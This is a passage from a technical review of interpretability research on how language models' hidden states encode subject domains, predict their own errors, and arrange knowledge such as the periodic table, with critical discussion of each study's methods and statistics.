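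This is weak evidence about academic fields. One school subject can't represent domain knowledge in general, and ARC is a science test, so one would expect its direction to resemble the biology direction. The low cosines may instead come from a poor estimate of the biology direction, since MMLU's validation sets contain only 10 to 30 questions per subject. On biology questions, the ARC direction beat the models' own probabilities by about 20 points in both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, while the biology direction gave no improvement in Qwen and 8 points in Gemma. The ARC direction also helped more on world history (13 points in Qwen and 22 in Gemma) than on chemistry (5 and 8), which is hard to explain if each field has its own direction.

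The answer format made a clearer difference. When Qwen and the other models judged fixed options, the ARC direction carried over to other factual tests. When a model wrote several free-form answers to trivia questions and the ARC direction was used to choose among them, accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 per cent. Perfect selection would have given 46.7 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this result to the change of format.

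A direction may work in two fields, such as medicine and law, even if the model stores knowledge of them in separate places. The model could still have one general signal of confidence, and a probe for correct answers might detect only that signal.

### Whether hidden states hold unexpressed knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also argue that models contain more knowledge than their outputs show, because using the directions to choose answers scored up to 32 points higher than using the models' probabilities on factual tests, and up to 52 points higher on TruthfulQA. But the probability method was a weak baseline. It scored each option by the average log-probability of its tokens, and Qwen-2.5-7B got only 48 per cent on ARC this way.

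Two studies that compared hidden states with stronger alternatives found much smaller gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a combination of output signals raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 2.9 points for a Qwen model and 6.0 for a Llama model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that hidden states were at most about 3 points more accurate than features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. Much of the apparent unexpressed knowledge may therefore come from the weak comparison.

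### Neurons that predict errors in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) make the strongest claim of separation between fields, in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* Earlier researchers had found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of feed-forward neurons were enough to predict whether a model would hallucinate, or state something false. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether the same neurons predict errors in other domains, using five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains. They counted any answer that didn't match the benchmark's as a hallucination.

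They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its output weight vector. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the total absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the "hallucination neurons" for that domain. The average AUROC was 78.3 within a domain and 56.3 across domains, and the gap ranged from 16 points in Llama-3.1-8B to 29 in Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives averages over the five models.

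| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Ethics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (trivia) | 86.1 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 51.0 |
| Law (what a cited case decided) | 52.5 | 79.6 | 55.6 | 69.8 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| Finance (sentiment of a statement) | 52.6 | 59.5 | 81.1 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 49.4 |
| Science (school exam questions) | 55.9 | 72.2 | 54.2 | 80.2 | 57.2 | 52.3 |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 60.1 | 57.8 | 61.8 | 54.7 | 84.6 | 53.0 |
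| Code (finding vulnerabilities) | 47.0 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 58.5 |

Vaddi and Vaddi weigh three explanations. Models may store each domain's knowledge in different neurons, so a failed retrieval involves different neurons in each domain. Models may also use separate reasoning circuits, such as one for applying precedents and another for analysing code. Or their confidence may be miscalibrated differently in each domain, so the neurons reflect the miscalibration and not the error itself. Vaddi and Vaddi favour the first two explanations, partly because law and science transfer to each other fairly well, which they attribute to structured logical reasoning in both.

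But law and science are also the only two multiple-choice tests in the set. The others require a short free answer, a sentiment label, a moral verdict or a decision on whether code is vulnerable. Task format could therefore explain both the general failure and the one partial success, and the design cannot separate its effect from that of subject.

Their other argument is based on transfers that scored below chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 21 on ethics. They read this as interference between domains, in which neurons that predict errors in code would predict correct answers in ethics. But that classifier scored only 56 on code itself, so it had hardly learned to predict errors there. It may have detected something simpler, such as which of two labels the model was about to give. If a model overuses "yes" in one task and underuses it in another, a neuron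 for "yes" will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples. With 13 right and 13 wrong answers, an uninformative classifier's AUROC has a standard error of about 11 points.

Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If these neurons stored the knowledge needed for an answer, the effect would probably have been larger, unless many other neurons held the same information.

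The list of neurons is unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with different random seeds, on average only 47 per cent of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that this is likely because an L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron more or less arbitrarily when several carry nearly the same signal. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron left out.

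They also tested transfer between three datasets with much the same format, all made up of open questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from the web). The trivia probe scored 87 on biomedical questions, higher than the 81 it scored on trivia. The biomedical probe fell from 97 on biomedical questions to 63 on trivia. The NQ-Open probe scored 81 on biomedicine although the neurons selected for the two datasets did not overlap, so different neurons need not carry different information. That probe ranked the biomedical answers well but put the boundary between right and wrong in the wrong place, so its balanced accuracy at its fixed threshold was only 54 per cent, where 50 is chance.

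Cavus and colleagues had an easier task than Vaddi and Vaddi, because they kept only questions that the model got right in all of ten attempts or in none, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Still, their signal transferred from trivia to a specialist field without the collapse that Vaddi and Vaddi found. This makes format a serious alternative to separate storage as an explanation for that collapse.

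### Movement of hidden states in science and in the humanities

Subjects can also differ in how hidden states change while a model works towards an answer. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, studied this on MMLU-Pro, whose subjects share a multiple-choice format. They did not train a probe on one field and move it to another. They applied the same two measurements everywhere, with h(t, l) standing for the hidden state of generated token t after layer l:

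change over time = length of h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)

change over layers = length of h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)

In Qwen3-0.6B, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, both changes tended to be larger when the final answer was correct. The gap between correct and incorrect answers was large in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology and much smaller in history and law. In Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks this training, the gap was small in every subject group.

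Furuya and Tanimura then combined the two measurements into one score, StALT, which averages the change over time and gives more weight to layers where the change over layers is large. In three larger Qwen3 models, StALT predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 77 to 80 in STEM subjects and 68 to 70 in a group that includes law, history, economics and health. The pattern did not hold for gpt-oss-20b, which scored 53 and 56.

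Response length shows a similar difference between the two groups of subjects. In the same Qwen3 models, predicting that shorter responses are correct scored 73 to 78 in STEM and 68 to 69 in the other group. Furuya and Tanimura found that StALT still predicted correctness among responses of similar length, but they checked this only on a mathematics test.

Furuya and Tanimura interpret the difference between subjects as a difference between reasoning and recall, so it need not mean that physics and law have separate representations. A result from within science supports this interpretation. Switching on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode improved accuracy on both mathematical problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions that also require specialist knowledge, but it raised StALT on the former and lowered it on the latter. They suggest that the longer responses on GPQA-Diamond include many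 tokens devoted to recalling facts and comparing options, which would lower the average.

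## The geometry of hidden states between and within fields

A probe needs only one direction that separates two fields, and that direction may account for very little of the variation in the hidden states. Geometric studies use the full set of hidden states, measuring which questions lie close together and in how many directions the states vary, and only then compare the result with subject labels. This is a harder test of whether fields are distinct, because medicine and law have to form separate groups without the use of labels. The same tools can show how a model arranges the facts within one field, such as the properties of the chemical elements.

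### Measuring dimensions and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The explained variance of each component is its share of the total variance. If hidden states had two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, the first component would explain 90 per cent of the variance. But if medical and legal questions differed only in the second coordinate, a plot of the first component would mix them completely.

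PCA counts straight directions, so it overstates the complexity of curved shapes. Points on a circle need two components, but from any point on the circle one can move only forwards or backwards, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Researchers estimate this number from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows as r to the power d, so the 32nd-nearest neighbour should be 2^(1/d) times as far away as the 16th. A ratio of 1.41 implies two dimensions and a ratio of 1.05 about fourteen. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that combines all neighbours up to the kth. With rⱼ for the distance to the jth-nearest neighbour, it is

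intrinsic dimension = 1 / (average of log(rₖ / rⱼ) over all points and all j below k)

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of hidden states are much smaller than the number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found values of about 15 to 22 in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, whose hidden states have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. The estimate describes how neighbouring points vary in one collection of texts, and it changes with the collection and the number of neighbours, so it doesn't mean that a model's knowledge fits into 22 numbers.

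Density-peak clustering finds regions where points are close together. The algorithm estimates the density around each point from the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. A point with a higher density than its neighbours is a peak, and every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. If chance could explain the dip in density between two peaks, the algorithm merges their clusters. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

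The adjusted Rand index then measures how well the clusters match the subjects. It considers every pair of questions and counts the pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by placing both questions together or by keeping them apart. Suppose there are three medical and three legal questions, and the algorithm puts all the medical ones and one legal one in one cluster and the remaining two legal ones in another. The groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs. Random clusters of the same sizes would agree on 7.6 pairs on average, so the index is

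(10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) = 0.32

A perfect match scores 1 and a random one about 0. The correction for chance matters a lot when there are many subjects. If items from 57 equally large subjects were sorted at random into 57 clusters, the clusters would still agree with the subjects on about 97 per cent of pairs, because nearly all pairs would be separated in both groupings.

### How a few large coordinates distort distances

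These measures all depend on distances or angles, and a few coordinates can dominate both. In many transformers, a handful of coordinates, which some researchers call rogue dimensions, take far larger values than the rest. In an invented example, a medical question has the hidden state (100, 3, 0) and a legal one has (100, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0.999, although the two vectors are perpendicular in the last two coordinates. A second medical question at (90, 3, 0) is 10 units from the first, while the legal question is only 4.2 units from it, so the first medical question's nearest neighbour is the legal one. PCA's first component would also lie mostly along the oversized coordinate.

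Subtracting the average removes the effect of a coordinate that is large but constant, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces the influence of one that varies widely. But large coordinates are not necessarily noise, so rescaling them may hide something the model relies on. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) treats unusually large activations as useful controls over the model. It masked hidden-state coordinates one at a time and measured the effect on accuracy in all 57 MMLU subjects. On average, only 12 of 2,304 coordinates cut accuracy by 4 per cent or more when masked, and the most important one cut it by 14.6 per cent. Every subject depended on a small set of coordinates, but this alone doesn't show whether the sets differ between subjects.

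### Fifty-seven subjects and the effect of examples

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) carried out the main geometric study of academic subjects, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They ran 9,181 MMLU questions, with at most 200 from each subject, through six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. At each layer, they applied density-peak clustering to the hidden states of the prompts' last tokens.

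When the prompt contained only the question, the clusters in Llama-3-8B matched the subjects poorly, with an adjusted Rand index below 0.27. Adding five solved examples before the question raised the index to 0.82 in the early layers. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of 32, more than 80 per cent of the members came from a single subject. Examples had a similar effect in Llama-3-70B, where the index reached 0.72, and in Mistral-7B, where it reached 0.63.

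The five examples almost certainly came from the same subject as the question. MMLU provides five per subject for this purpose. Doimo and colleagues drew on that set, mention only one departure from standard practice, the order of the examples, and call the longer prompt "contextually relevant". Two biology questions would then come with the same five examples, so most of the text in their prompts would be identical.

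Text shared between prompts can produce clusters by itself. Suppose a hidden state were the average of six vectors, one for each of the five examples in the prompt and one for the question. Two biology prompts would share the five example vectors, so the distance between them would be a sixth of the distance between their question vectors. Prompts from different subjects would share no vectors and would be much further apart. The clusters could then match the subjects almost perfectly even if the model had no representation of biology as a field.

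A transformer does more than average its inputs, but its last token can attend to every example. The match also peaked after three or four layers, and the peak moved earlier as the number of examples grew. Doimo and colleagues think this is because relevant context helps a model identify the subject sooner and more accurately, but the repeated text could also produce this pattern. Putting legal examples before biology questions, or the same five examples before every question, would help tell these explanations apart. Doimo and colleagues varied the number of examples but not their subject, and they say that more varied contexts would strengthen the study. In a second test on about 6,700 questions from other datasets, mostly in science, the index with examples again exceeded 0.8, but repeated text could have raised that figure too.

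The result without examples is therefore a better guide to how far the subjects separate by themselves. It was about 0.25 in the two Llama 3 models and below 0.18 in less accurate ones. Even these figures may be too high if the prompts kept MMLU's usual opening line, which names the subject.

A low index does not mean that the arrangement is random. Without examples, some large clusters contained many subjects, but clusters from the same broad area still tended to lie close together. With examples, Llama-3-8B showed four main groups:

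- medicine and biology
- philosophy, jurisprudence and moral disputes
- mathematics, physics and chemistry
- machine learning and computer science

Chemistry lies near physics even though the two subjects have different examples, so repeated examples cannot easily explain their closeness. Shared vocabulary could explain it, and the study doesn't rule this out. Either way, the separation between fields is a matter of degree, with chemistry much closer to physics than to jurisprudence.

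### From subjects to answer letters

The arrangement of hidden states in Llama-3-8B changes abruptly halfway through the model. The intrinsic dimension starts at about 2.5 and peaks near layer 16, at 14 without examples in the prompt and 16.5 with five, then drops sharply over the next three layers. With examples, the number of clusters falls from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20. The other models showed broadly the same two phases, although Llama-2-7B had no peak in intrinsic dimension. The cluster counts near the peak may be inexact, because density estimates become unreliable somewhere above 15 to 20 dimensions.

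Doimo and colleagues attribute the change to the task. The model has to choose one of four letters, so questions with the same answer should move closer together in later layers. This was clearest in models they fine-tuned on up to 1,439 MMLU questions. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters held more than 70 per cent of the questions, and in these clusters the most common letter was the answer to over 90 per cent of the questions. The index for agreement with the answer letters was about 0.25. In the same model without fine-tuning, it stayed below 0.05 even with five examples. Llama-3-70B reached 0.35 to 0.40 with examples and no fine-tuning. Late layers therefore group questions strongly by letter in only some models.

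In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models and found that six scientific topics occupied low-dimensional, linearly separable subspaces. The separation became more pronounced in deeper layers, which seems to contradict the early peak for subjects.

Both results can be true of the same hidden states. Suppose that in a late layer the first coordinate is 0, 30, 60 or 90 for the answers A to D, and the second is 0 for medicine and 1 for law. A clustering algorithm will find four clusters, one for each letter, each containing both subjects. But a straight line at 0.5 on the second coordinate separates the subjects perfectly. The subject is easy to read from the hidden states even though it accounts for little of the distance between questions. The two studies also differ in their subjects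 and texts. Six scientific topics are easier to separate than 57 exam subjects, some of which are nearly the same, and only some kinds of text require a model to choose an answer letter.

The prompt also affects linear separability. Saglam and colleagues found that topics became more separable under prompts that elicited structured reasoning or alignment behaviour, even when the surface content stayed the same. A measurement of the separation between two fields may therefore not hold under different instructions.

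Other measures suggest different answers about depth. *Embracing Anisotropy* shows subject clusters throughout the layers in plots made with t-SNE, which draws neighbouring points close together on a page. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and they don't measure how well the groups match the subjects. *Layer by Layer* finds that hidden states from middle layers can be more useful for other tasks than those from the last layer. The most useful layer may not be the one with the clearest subject clusters.

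### The periodic table as a spiral

Within a single field, researchers can compare a model's arrangement of facts with one that specialists already use. The periodic table is convenient for this because each element has a definite place in it. Atomic number, r, increases by one from each element to the next. An element's period, p, is its row, and its group, g, is its column, numbered from 1 to 18. Elements in the same group tend to have similar chemical properties.

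In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) looked for this structure in Llama models. They inserted the names of the first 50 elements into 11 sentence templates and recorded the last token's hidden states. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-70B, these states grouped by template. By layer 50 of 80, the states from the 11 prompts for each element formed a small cluster, and the clusters were ordered by atomic number. Elements in the same group or period were also near one another, although the prompts were only about atomic number.

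If one wraps the periodic table round a cylinder, each row becomes a turn of a spiral and elements of the same group line up. Lei and Cooper gave each element the coordinates

(cos θ, sin θ, r), where θ = 2πg/18

Neon, in group 18, is at 360 degrees, and sodium, the next element, is at 20 degrees, so the path continues smoothly into the next turn. A spiral that widens as the atomic number rises was also tried.

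They compressed the hidden states with PCA and fitted a linear regression from the compressed states to the coordinates of the spiral. Such a fit shows only that the spiral is readable, so they also tested whether it could produce correct answers. For each element, they used its place on the spiral and the hidden states of the other elements to predict what its own hidden state should be:

predicted state = average state + W⁺ × (element's place on the spiral − average state's place)

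Here W⁺ reverses the regression, mapping a movement along the spiral to a movement among the compressed hidden states. They gave the model a prompt that ended "the atomic number of element", without naming an element. At layer 20, they replaced the final word's hidden state with the prediction and checked which number the model gave.

The table gives the results for different shapes. R² measures how well the answers matched the correct numbers overall. A perfect match scores 1, and a negative value means the answers were worse than giving the average every time.

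| Shape | Answers within 2 of the correct number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Widening spiral (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral (cos θ, sin θ, r) | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening circles stacked by row (r cos θ, r sin θ, p) | 62% | 0.67 |
| Circles stacked by row (cos θ, sin θ, p) | 60% | 0.51 |
| Three-dimensional grid (r, g, p) | 48% | 0.81 |
| Flat widening circle (r cos θ, r sin θ) | 40% | −0.14 |
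| Straight line (r) | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Straight line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

The best evidence for a periodic component comes from shuffling the spiral's angles. The shuffled spiral keeps the correct atomic numbers, but only 20 per cent of answers were close, compared with 70 per cent for the correct spiral. The angle therefore contains information that the model can use.

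The evidence for a spiral in particular is weaker. A straight line had the highest R², so the best shape depends on the criterion. Lei and Cooper prefer to count close answers because, in the model's last layer, the distance between two numerals follows their numerical difference only over short ranges. Even by that criterion, the best spiral gave close answers for only six more of the 50 elements than the circles stacked by row did.

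The control with plain numbers contained no chemistry, yet it produced close answers 48 per cent of the time, as often as the grid and more often than the straight line. Part of the spiral's success may therefore come from how the model represents numbers in general. A spiral with a different period, such as ten, would have shown whether the columns of the periodic table matter or any regular cycle would help, but none of the ten tests used one.

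Lei and Cooper's method can only test shapes that a researcher proposes, so it might miss a better one. They acknowledge that it may oversimplify the model's non-linear structure. Their results support the conclusion that the hidden states contain both the order of the elements and something periodic. *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?*, a later account of the finding, goes further than this and says that the spiral aligns with the conceptual structure of the table.

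The widening spiral worked best from about layer 20 to layer 30. Errors fell gradually before that range and rose steeply after it. The rise doesn't show that the spiral disappears, because Lei and Cooper replaced only one token's hidden state, and by then other tokens may already have passed on the information that determines the answer. The model also began to answer with words instead of numbers, and they counted each such answer as an error of 50.

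Lei and Cooper also trained linear probes to read several properties of the elements. Until the later layers, probes read an element's group as well from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about its group. In the later layers, they did much worse on the atomic number prompts. This suggests that the middle layers contain related facts as well as the one the prompt is about. But each element appeared in 11 prompts, so a probe could have memorised each element's group unless the researchers kept all of an element's prompts together when they split the data. The probes for different properties also pointed in more similar directions in the middle layers than near the end, which Lei and Cooper interpret as overlap followed by separation. Some of that similarity is unavoidable, because atomic number and period rise together.

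*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* finds that some concepts can be read from single hidden states of a small Gemma 4 model, while the orientation of a physical law appears in controlled changes from one state to another. A map of individual states could therefore miss part of what the model represents about a field.

### Comparing a model's map with an expert's

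Representational similarity analysis compares two arrangements of the same items without proposing a shape for either. The researcher lists the distances between all pairs of items in each arrangement, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists, which ignores the absolute size of the distances. Suppose a model puts medicine and biology closest together, medicine and law next, and biology and law furthest apart. If an expert agrees about the closest pair but reverses the other two, the correlation is 0.5.

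In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) applied this method to posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health. They used two Qwen3 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and averaged the vectors for each community. For the expert map, they listed the symptoms associated with each community and measured how little the lists overlapped. For example, a list of just low mood and insomnia and a list of just worry and insomnia would share one symptom out of three, so their distance would be 2/3.

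Over all 28 communities, the correlation with the expert map was 0.70 for the smaller model's map and 0.74 for the larger model's. Most of this could come from separating mental health from other topics. The 11 communities on other topics had no symptoms in the expert map, so a map that made only this distinction would have a correlation of 0.71 with it. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the 17 mental-health communities as the main test. Among these, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.63, so the models also recovered some of the finer structure.

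Fine-tuning the models to identify the community behind a post raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.76. The training used no symptom lists, so learning to tell the communities apart also brought the map closer to the expert's. But the communities also differ in topic and style, and when Zhu and colleagues controlled for topic across all 28 communities, the correlations fell to between 0.42 and 0.49. They did not control for the broad mental-health division at the same time, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect that division rather than finer clinical relationships.

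The layer at which hidden states best match human judgements can differ between domains. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared hidden states at every layer with human judgements of how similar colours, musical pitches, emotions and tastes are. The match for colour usually peaked before or around the middle of the model and then weakened, whereas the match for emotion remained fairly stable in later layers. The match for taste appeared early and faded quickly. These are domains of perception and feeling, not academic fields, but the results show a risk in comparing fields at a single layer, because that layer may suit one field better than another.

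### Whether domains share a representation of hierarchy

Many bodies of knowledge are hierarchical, with species inside families and cities inside countries. One way to look for a hierarchy in hidden states is to test whether the distances between them resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs. On a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so half the difference between them, called the Gromov hyperbolicity, measures the departure from a tree. For the corners of a square with sides of 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so the hyperbolicity is 0.41, or 0.29 after division by the largest distance.

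Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this measure to the tokens within individual prompts in ten models. They report that middle layers are far from tree-like and final layers are closer to a tree. For code prompts, the final-layer value was 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 in a version specialised in programming. Code was the least tree-like of four domains in the general model and the most tree-like in the specialised one. Mathematical specialisation instead raised the value for mathematics prompts, from 0.55 to 0.60.

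The formula that Yang and colleagues print cannot give a value above 0.29 for ordinary straight-line distances, yet their values run from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Their calculation must differ from the formula in some way, so the results are weak evidence about trees. They may still reflect a real difference between the two models' hidden states for code.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested hierarchies more directly in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted linear transformations between the hidden state of an item, such as Osaka, and that of its parent, Japan, and used these to derive a direction for each parent. They decoded an item's parent by choosing the direction with the largest dot product with the item's hidden state. They also tried to change the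 model's answer by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's, for example to move Paris from France to Germany. The test used branches of each hierarchy left out of training.

Depending on the domain, decoding identified the correct parent for 52 to 93 per cent of items in Llama 3.1 8B, and 35 to 67 per cent of interventions succeeded. Research topics, the domain closest to academic fields, had the lowest scores on both tests. On a smaller set of examples that all four models in the study could answer, 12 to 19 per cent of interventions on research topics succeeded.

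Sakata and colleagues then applied each domain's transformations to other domains. Decoding still worked fairly well for many pairs of domains, but interventions became much less effective and for some pairs almost never succeeded. Each domain's hierarchy worked best with about 150 to 250 linear dimensions, which overlapped less between domains than within them. These numbers are compatible with the much lower intrinsic dimensions in other studies, because a curved surface with few local directions can span many linear dimensions.

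The arrangements within these subspaces had similar shapes across domains. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and words from ordinary text (smaller distances mean greater similarity). Some of that difference may come from the method, because the vectors for the hierarchical domains had passed through the fitted transformations, while those for ordinary words came directly from the model.

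The five domains therefore look partly shared when researchers decode their hierarchies and largely separate when they intervene. In Doimo and Saglam's results, how separate academic subjects look also depends on the measure, the layer and the prompt. Separation between fields is a matter of degree, and no single layer or measure gives the correct amount.

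## How concentrated hidden states are on difficult and unfamiliar material

Clusters and subspaces describe how hidden states lie relative to one another, whereas concentration describes a single hidden state. A hidden state is concentrated if a few dozen coordinates account for most of its squared length, and spread out if thousands contribute similar amounts. Jin and colleagues found that the final hidden states of language models become more concentrated as tasks get harder, and they argue that concentration reflects how unfamiliar the material is to the model. If so, measuring it could be a quick way to see how well a model knows a specialised field. The evidence that concentration rises with difficulty is fairly solid for averages over many questions, but the evidence linking it to unfamiliarity is much weaker.

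### Three measures of concentration

Top-k energy is the share of a hidden state's squared length carried by its largest k per cent of coordinates:

Top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k per cent of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the absolute values with the length of the vector. For d coordinates it is

Hoyer sparsity = (√d − sum of absolute values / length) / (√d − 1)

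Effective rank starts from each coordinate's share of the squared length, pᵢ, and treats these shares as probabilities:

effective rank = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ) / d

Unlike the first two measures, effective rank falls as a vector becomes more concentrated. The table shows all three measures for vectors with ten coordinates.

| Vector | Top-10% energy | Hoyer sparsity | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
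| Ten equal entries | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| One entry of 3 and nine of 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| One non-zero entry | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the entry of 3 contributes 9 to the squared length and the other nine entries together contribute 9, so the largest coordinate accounts for half of the squared length. The absolute values add up to 12 and the length is √18, or 4.24, so the Hoyer sparsity is (3.16 − 2.83) / 2.16 = 0.15.

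These measures describe the hidden state in the model's own coordinates, without limiting a classifier to a few neurons, as k-sparse probing does, or using features from a learned dictionary. They therefore depend on the choice of axes. If the three vectors in the table have the same length, a rotation can turn any of them into any other, and rotating a vector can give its Top-10% energy any value from 0.1 to 1. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses a rotation to spread one large coordinate evenly over all the others.

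*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used a rotation to remove the unusually large coordinates in Llama 2's hidden states without changing the model's output. Two models can therefore produce the same output but have very different Top-k energies.

Randomly rotating a long vector makes its coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution, which gives a baseline of about 0.28 for Top-5% energy and 0.48 for effective rank. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed the normal shape in a model with 200 million parameters. Models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so a transformer doesn't need its unusually large coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these coordinates are a side effect of Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each parameter separately.

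### Four kinds of difficulty

Jin and colleagues measured the last token's hidden state after the final layer in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They asked the models to answer without written reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when they reasoned step by step. They made the task harder in four ways.

The first was to use harder mathematics. MATH-500 contains 500 problems at five levels, from basic arithmetic to competition questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, all three measures indicated greater concentration on harder problems, and each had a correlation with difficulty level above 0.89 in absolute value.

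For the second, they took questions from the 14 disciplines of MMLU-Pro, which normally have ten options, and added five or ten wrong options made by altering existing ones, for example by flipping the sign of a number. Average concentration in Qwen2.5-3B rose with each addition.

The third test put a false statement before the question. For example, one passage correctly states that an equation shows the equality of two expressions, and the altered version changes "two" to "nine". In Qwen2.5-3B, the altered passages raised Top-5% energy by about 0.06 and Hoyer sparsity by 0.04, and lowered effective rank by 0.03. Three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

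Finally, they kept the question fixed and lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Longer contexts produced more concentrated states in the final layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, but made little difference in the middle layers.

The effect is much weaker for single problems than the figure of 0.89 suggests. That figure presumably comes from the averages of five levels, which hide most of the variation between problems. Jin and colleagues also used DeepMath-103K, a larger set in which each problem has a difficulty score. The correlation between difficulty and Top-10% energy in this set was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounted for about 2 and 7 per cent of the variation. If both quantities were normally distributed, the harder of two random problems would have the more concentrated hidden states 54 per cent of the time in the first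 model and 59 per cent in the second. For Qwen2.5-7B they report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with 10,000 problems a correlation of 0.23 would produce a p-value that small.

At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation with Top-10% energy was −0.09, so the pattern was slightly reversed. Doimo and colleagues found their clearest subject clusters in early layers, and Lei and Cooper found the structure of the periodic table in middle layers. Concentration is therefore least informative about difficulty in the layers where other studies found the most structure within and between fields.

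Jin and colleagues also used concentration to choose worked examples for a prompt, selecting examples whose Top-k energy matched that of the new question. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best competing method, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

### Concentration during training

To see where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an invented knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by relations. Some of the graph's facts follow from others by rules, just as x must be a grandparent of z if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z. The models learned from short strings such as "Q12 P5 Q40", where the relation P5 connects the entities Q12 and Q40.

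The models were tested on facts from the training data and on two sets of unseen facts, one derived from rules of at least three steps and the other from rules of one or two steps. The facts from the shorter rules were harder because those rules often allowed several correct answers. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 1.34 billion parameters.

| | Training facts | Unseen, long rules | Unseen, short rules |
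|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 1,500 steps | 78% | 57% | 37% |
| Accuracy after 2,500 steps | 81% | 63% | 38% |
| Top-5% energy after 1,500 steps | 30.28% | 30.54% | 30.84% |
| Top-5% energy after 2,500 steps | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |

Concentration rises with difficulty at both points, but only by about half a percentage point. In the smaller models, the short-rule facts are still slightly more concentrated than the training facts, but the long-rule facts are not. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern appears only in models with enough capacity and training.

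They also followed a fixed set of training facts through 5,000 steps. Top-5% energy rose from 0.275 before training to about 0.318 after 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near chance to above 60 per cent. The energy then fell back to 0.278 as accuracy settled at around 75 per cent. In their account, the model first selects a few useful features and later spreads well-learned material over many more. Unfamiliar inputs stay concentrated because this spreading is incomplete for them.

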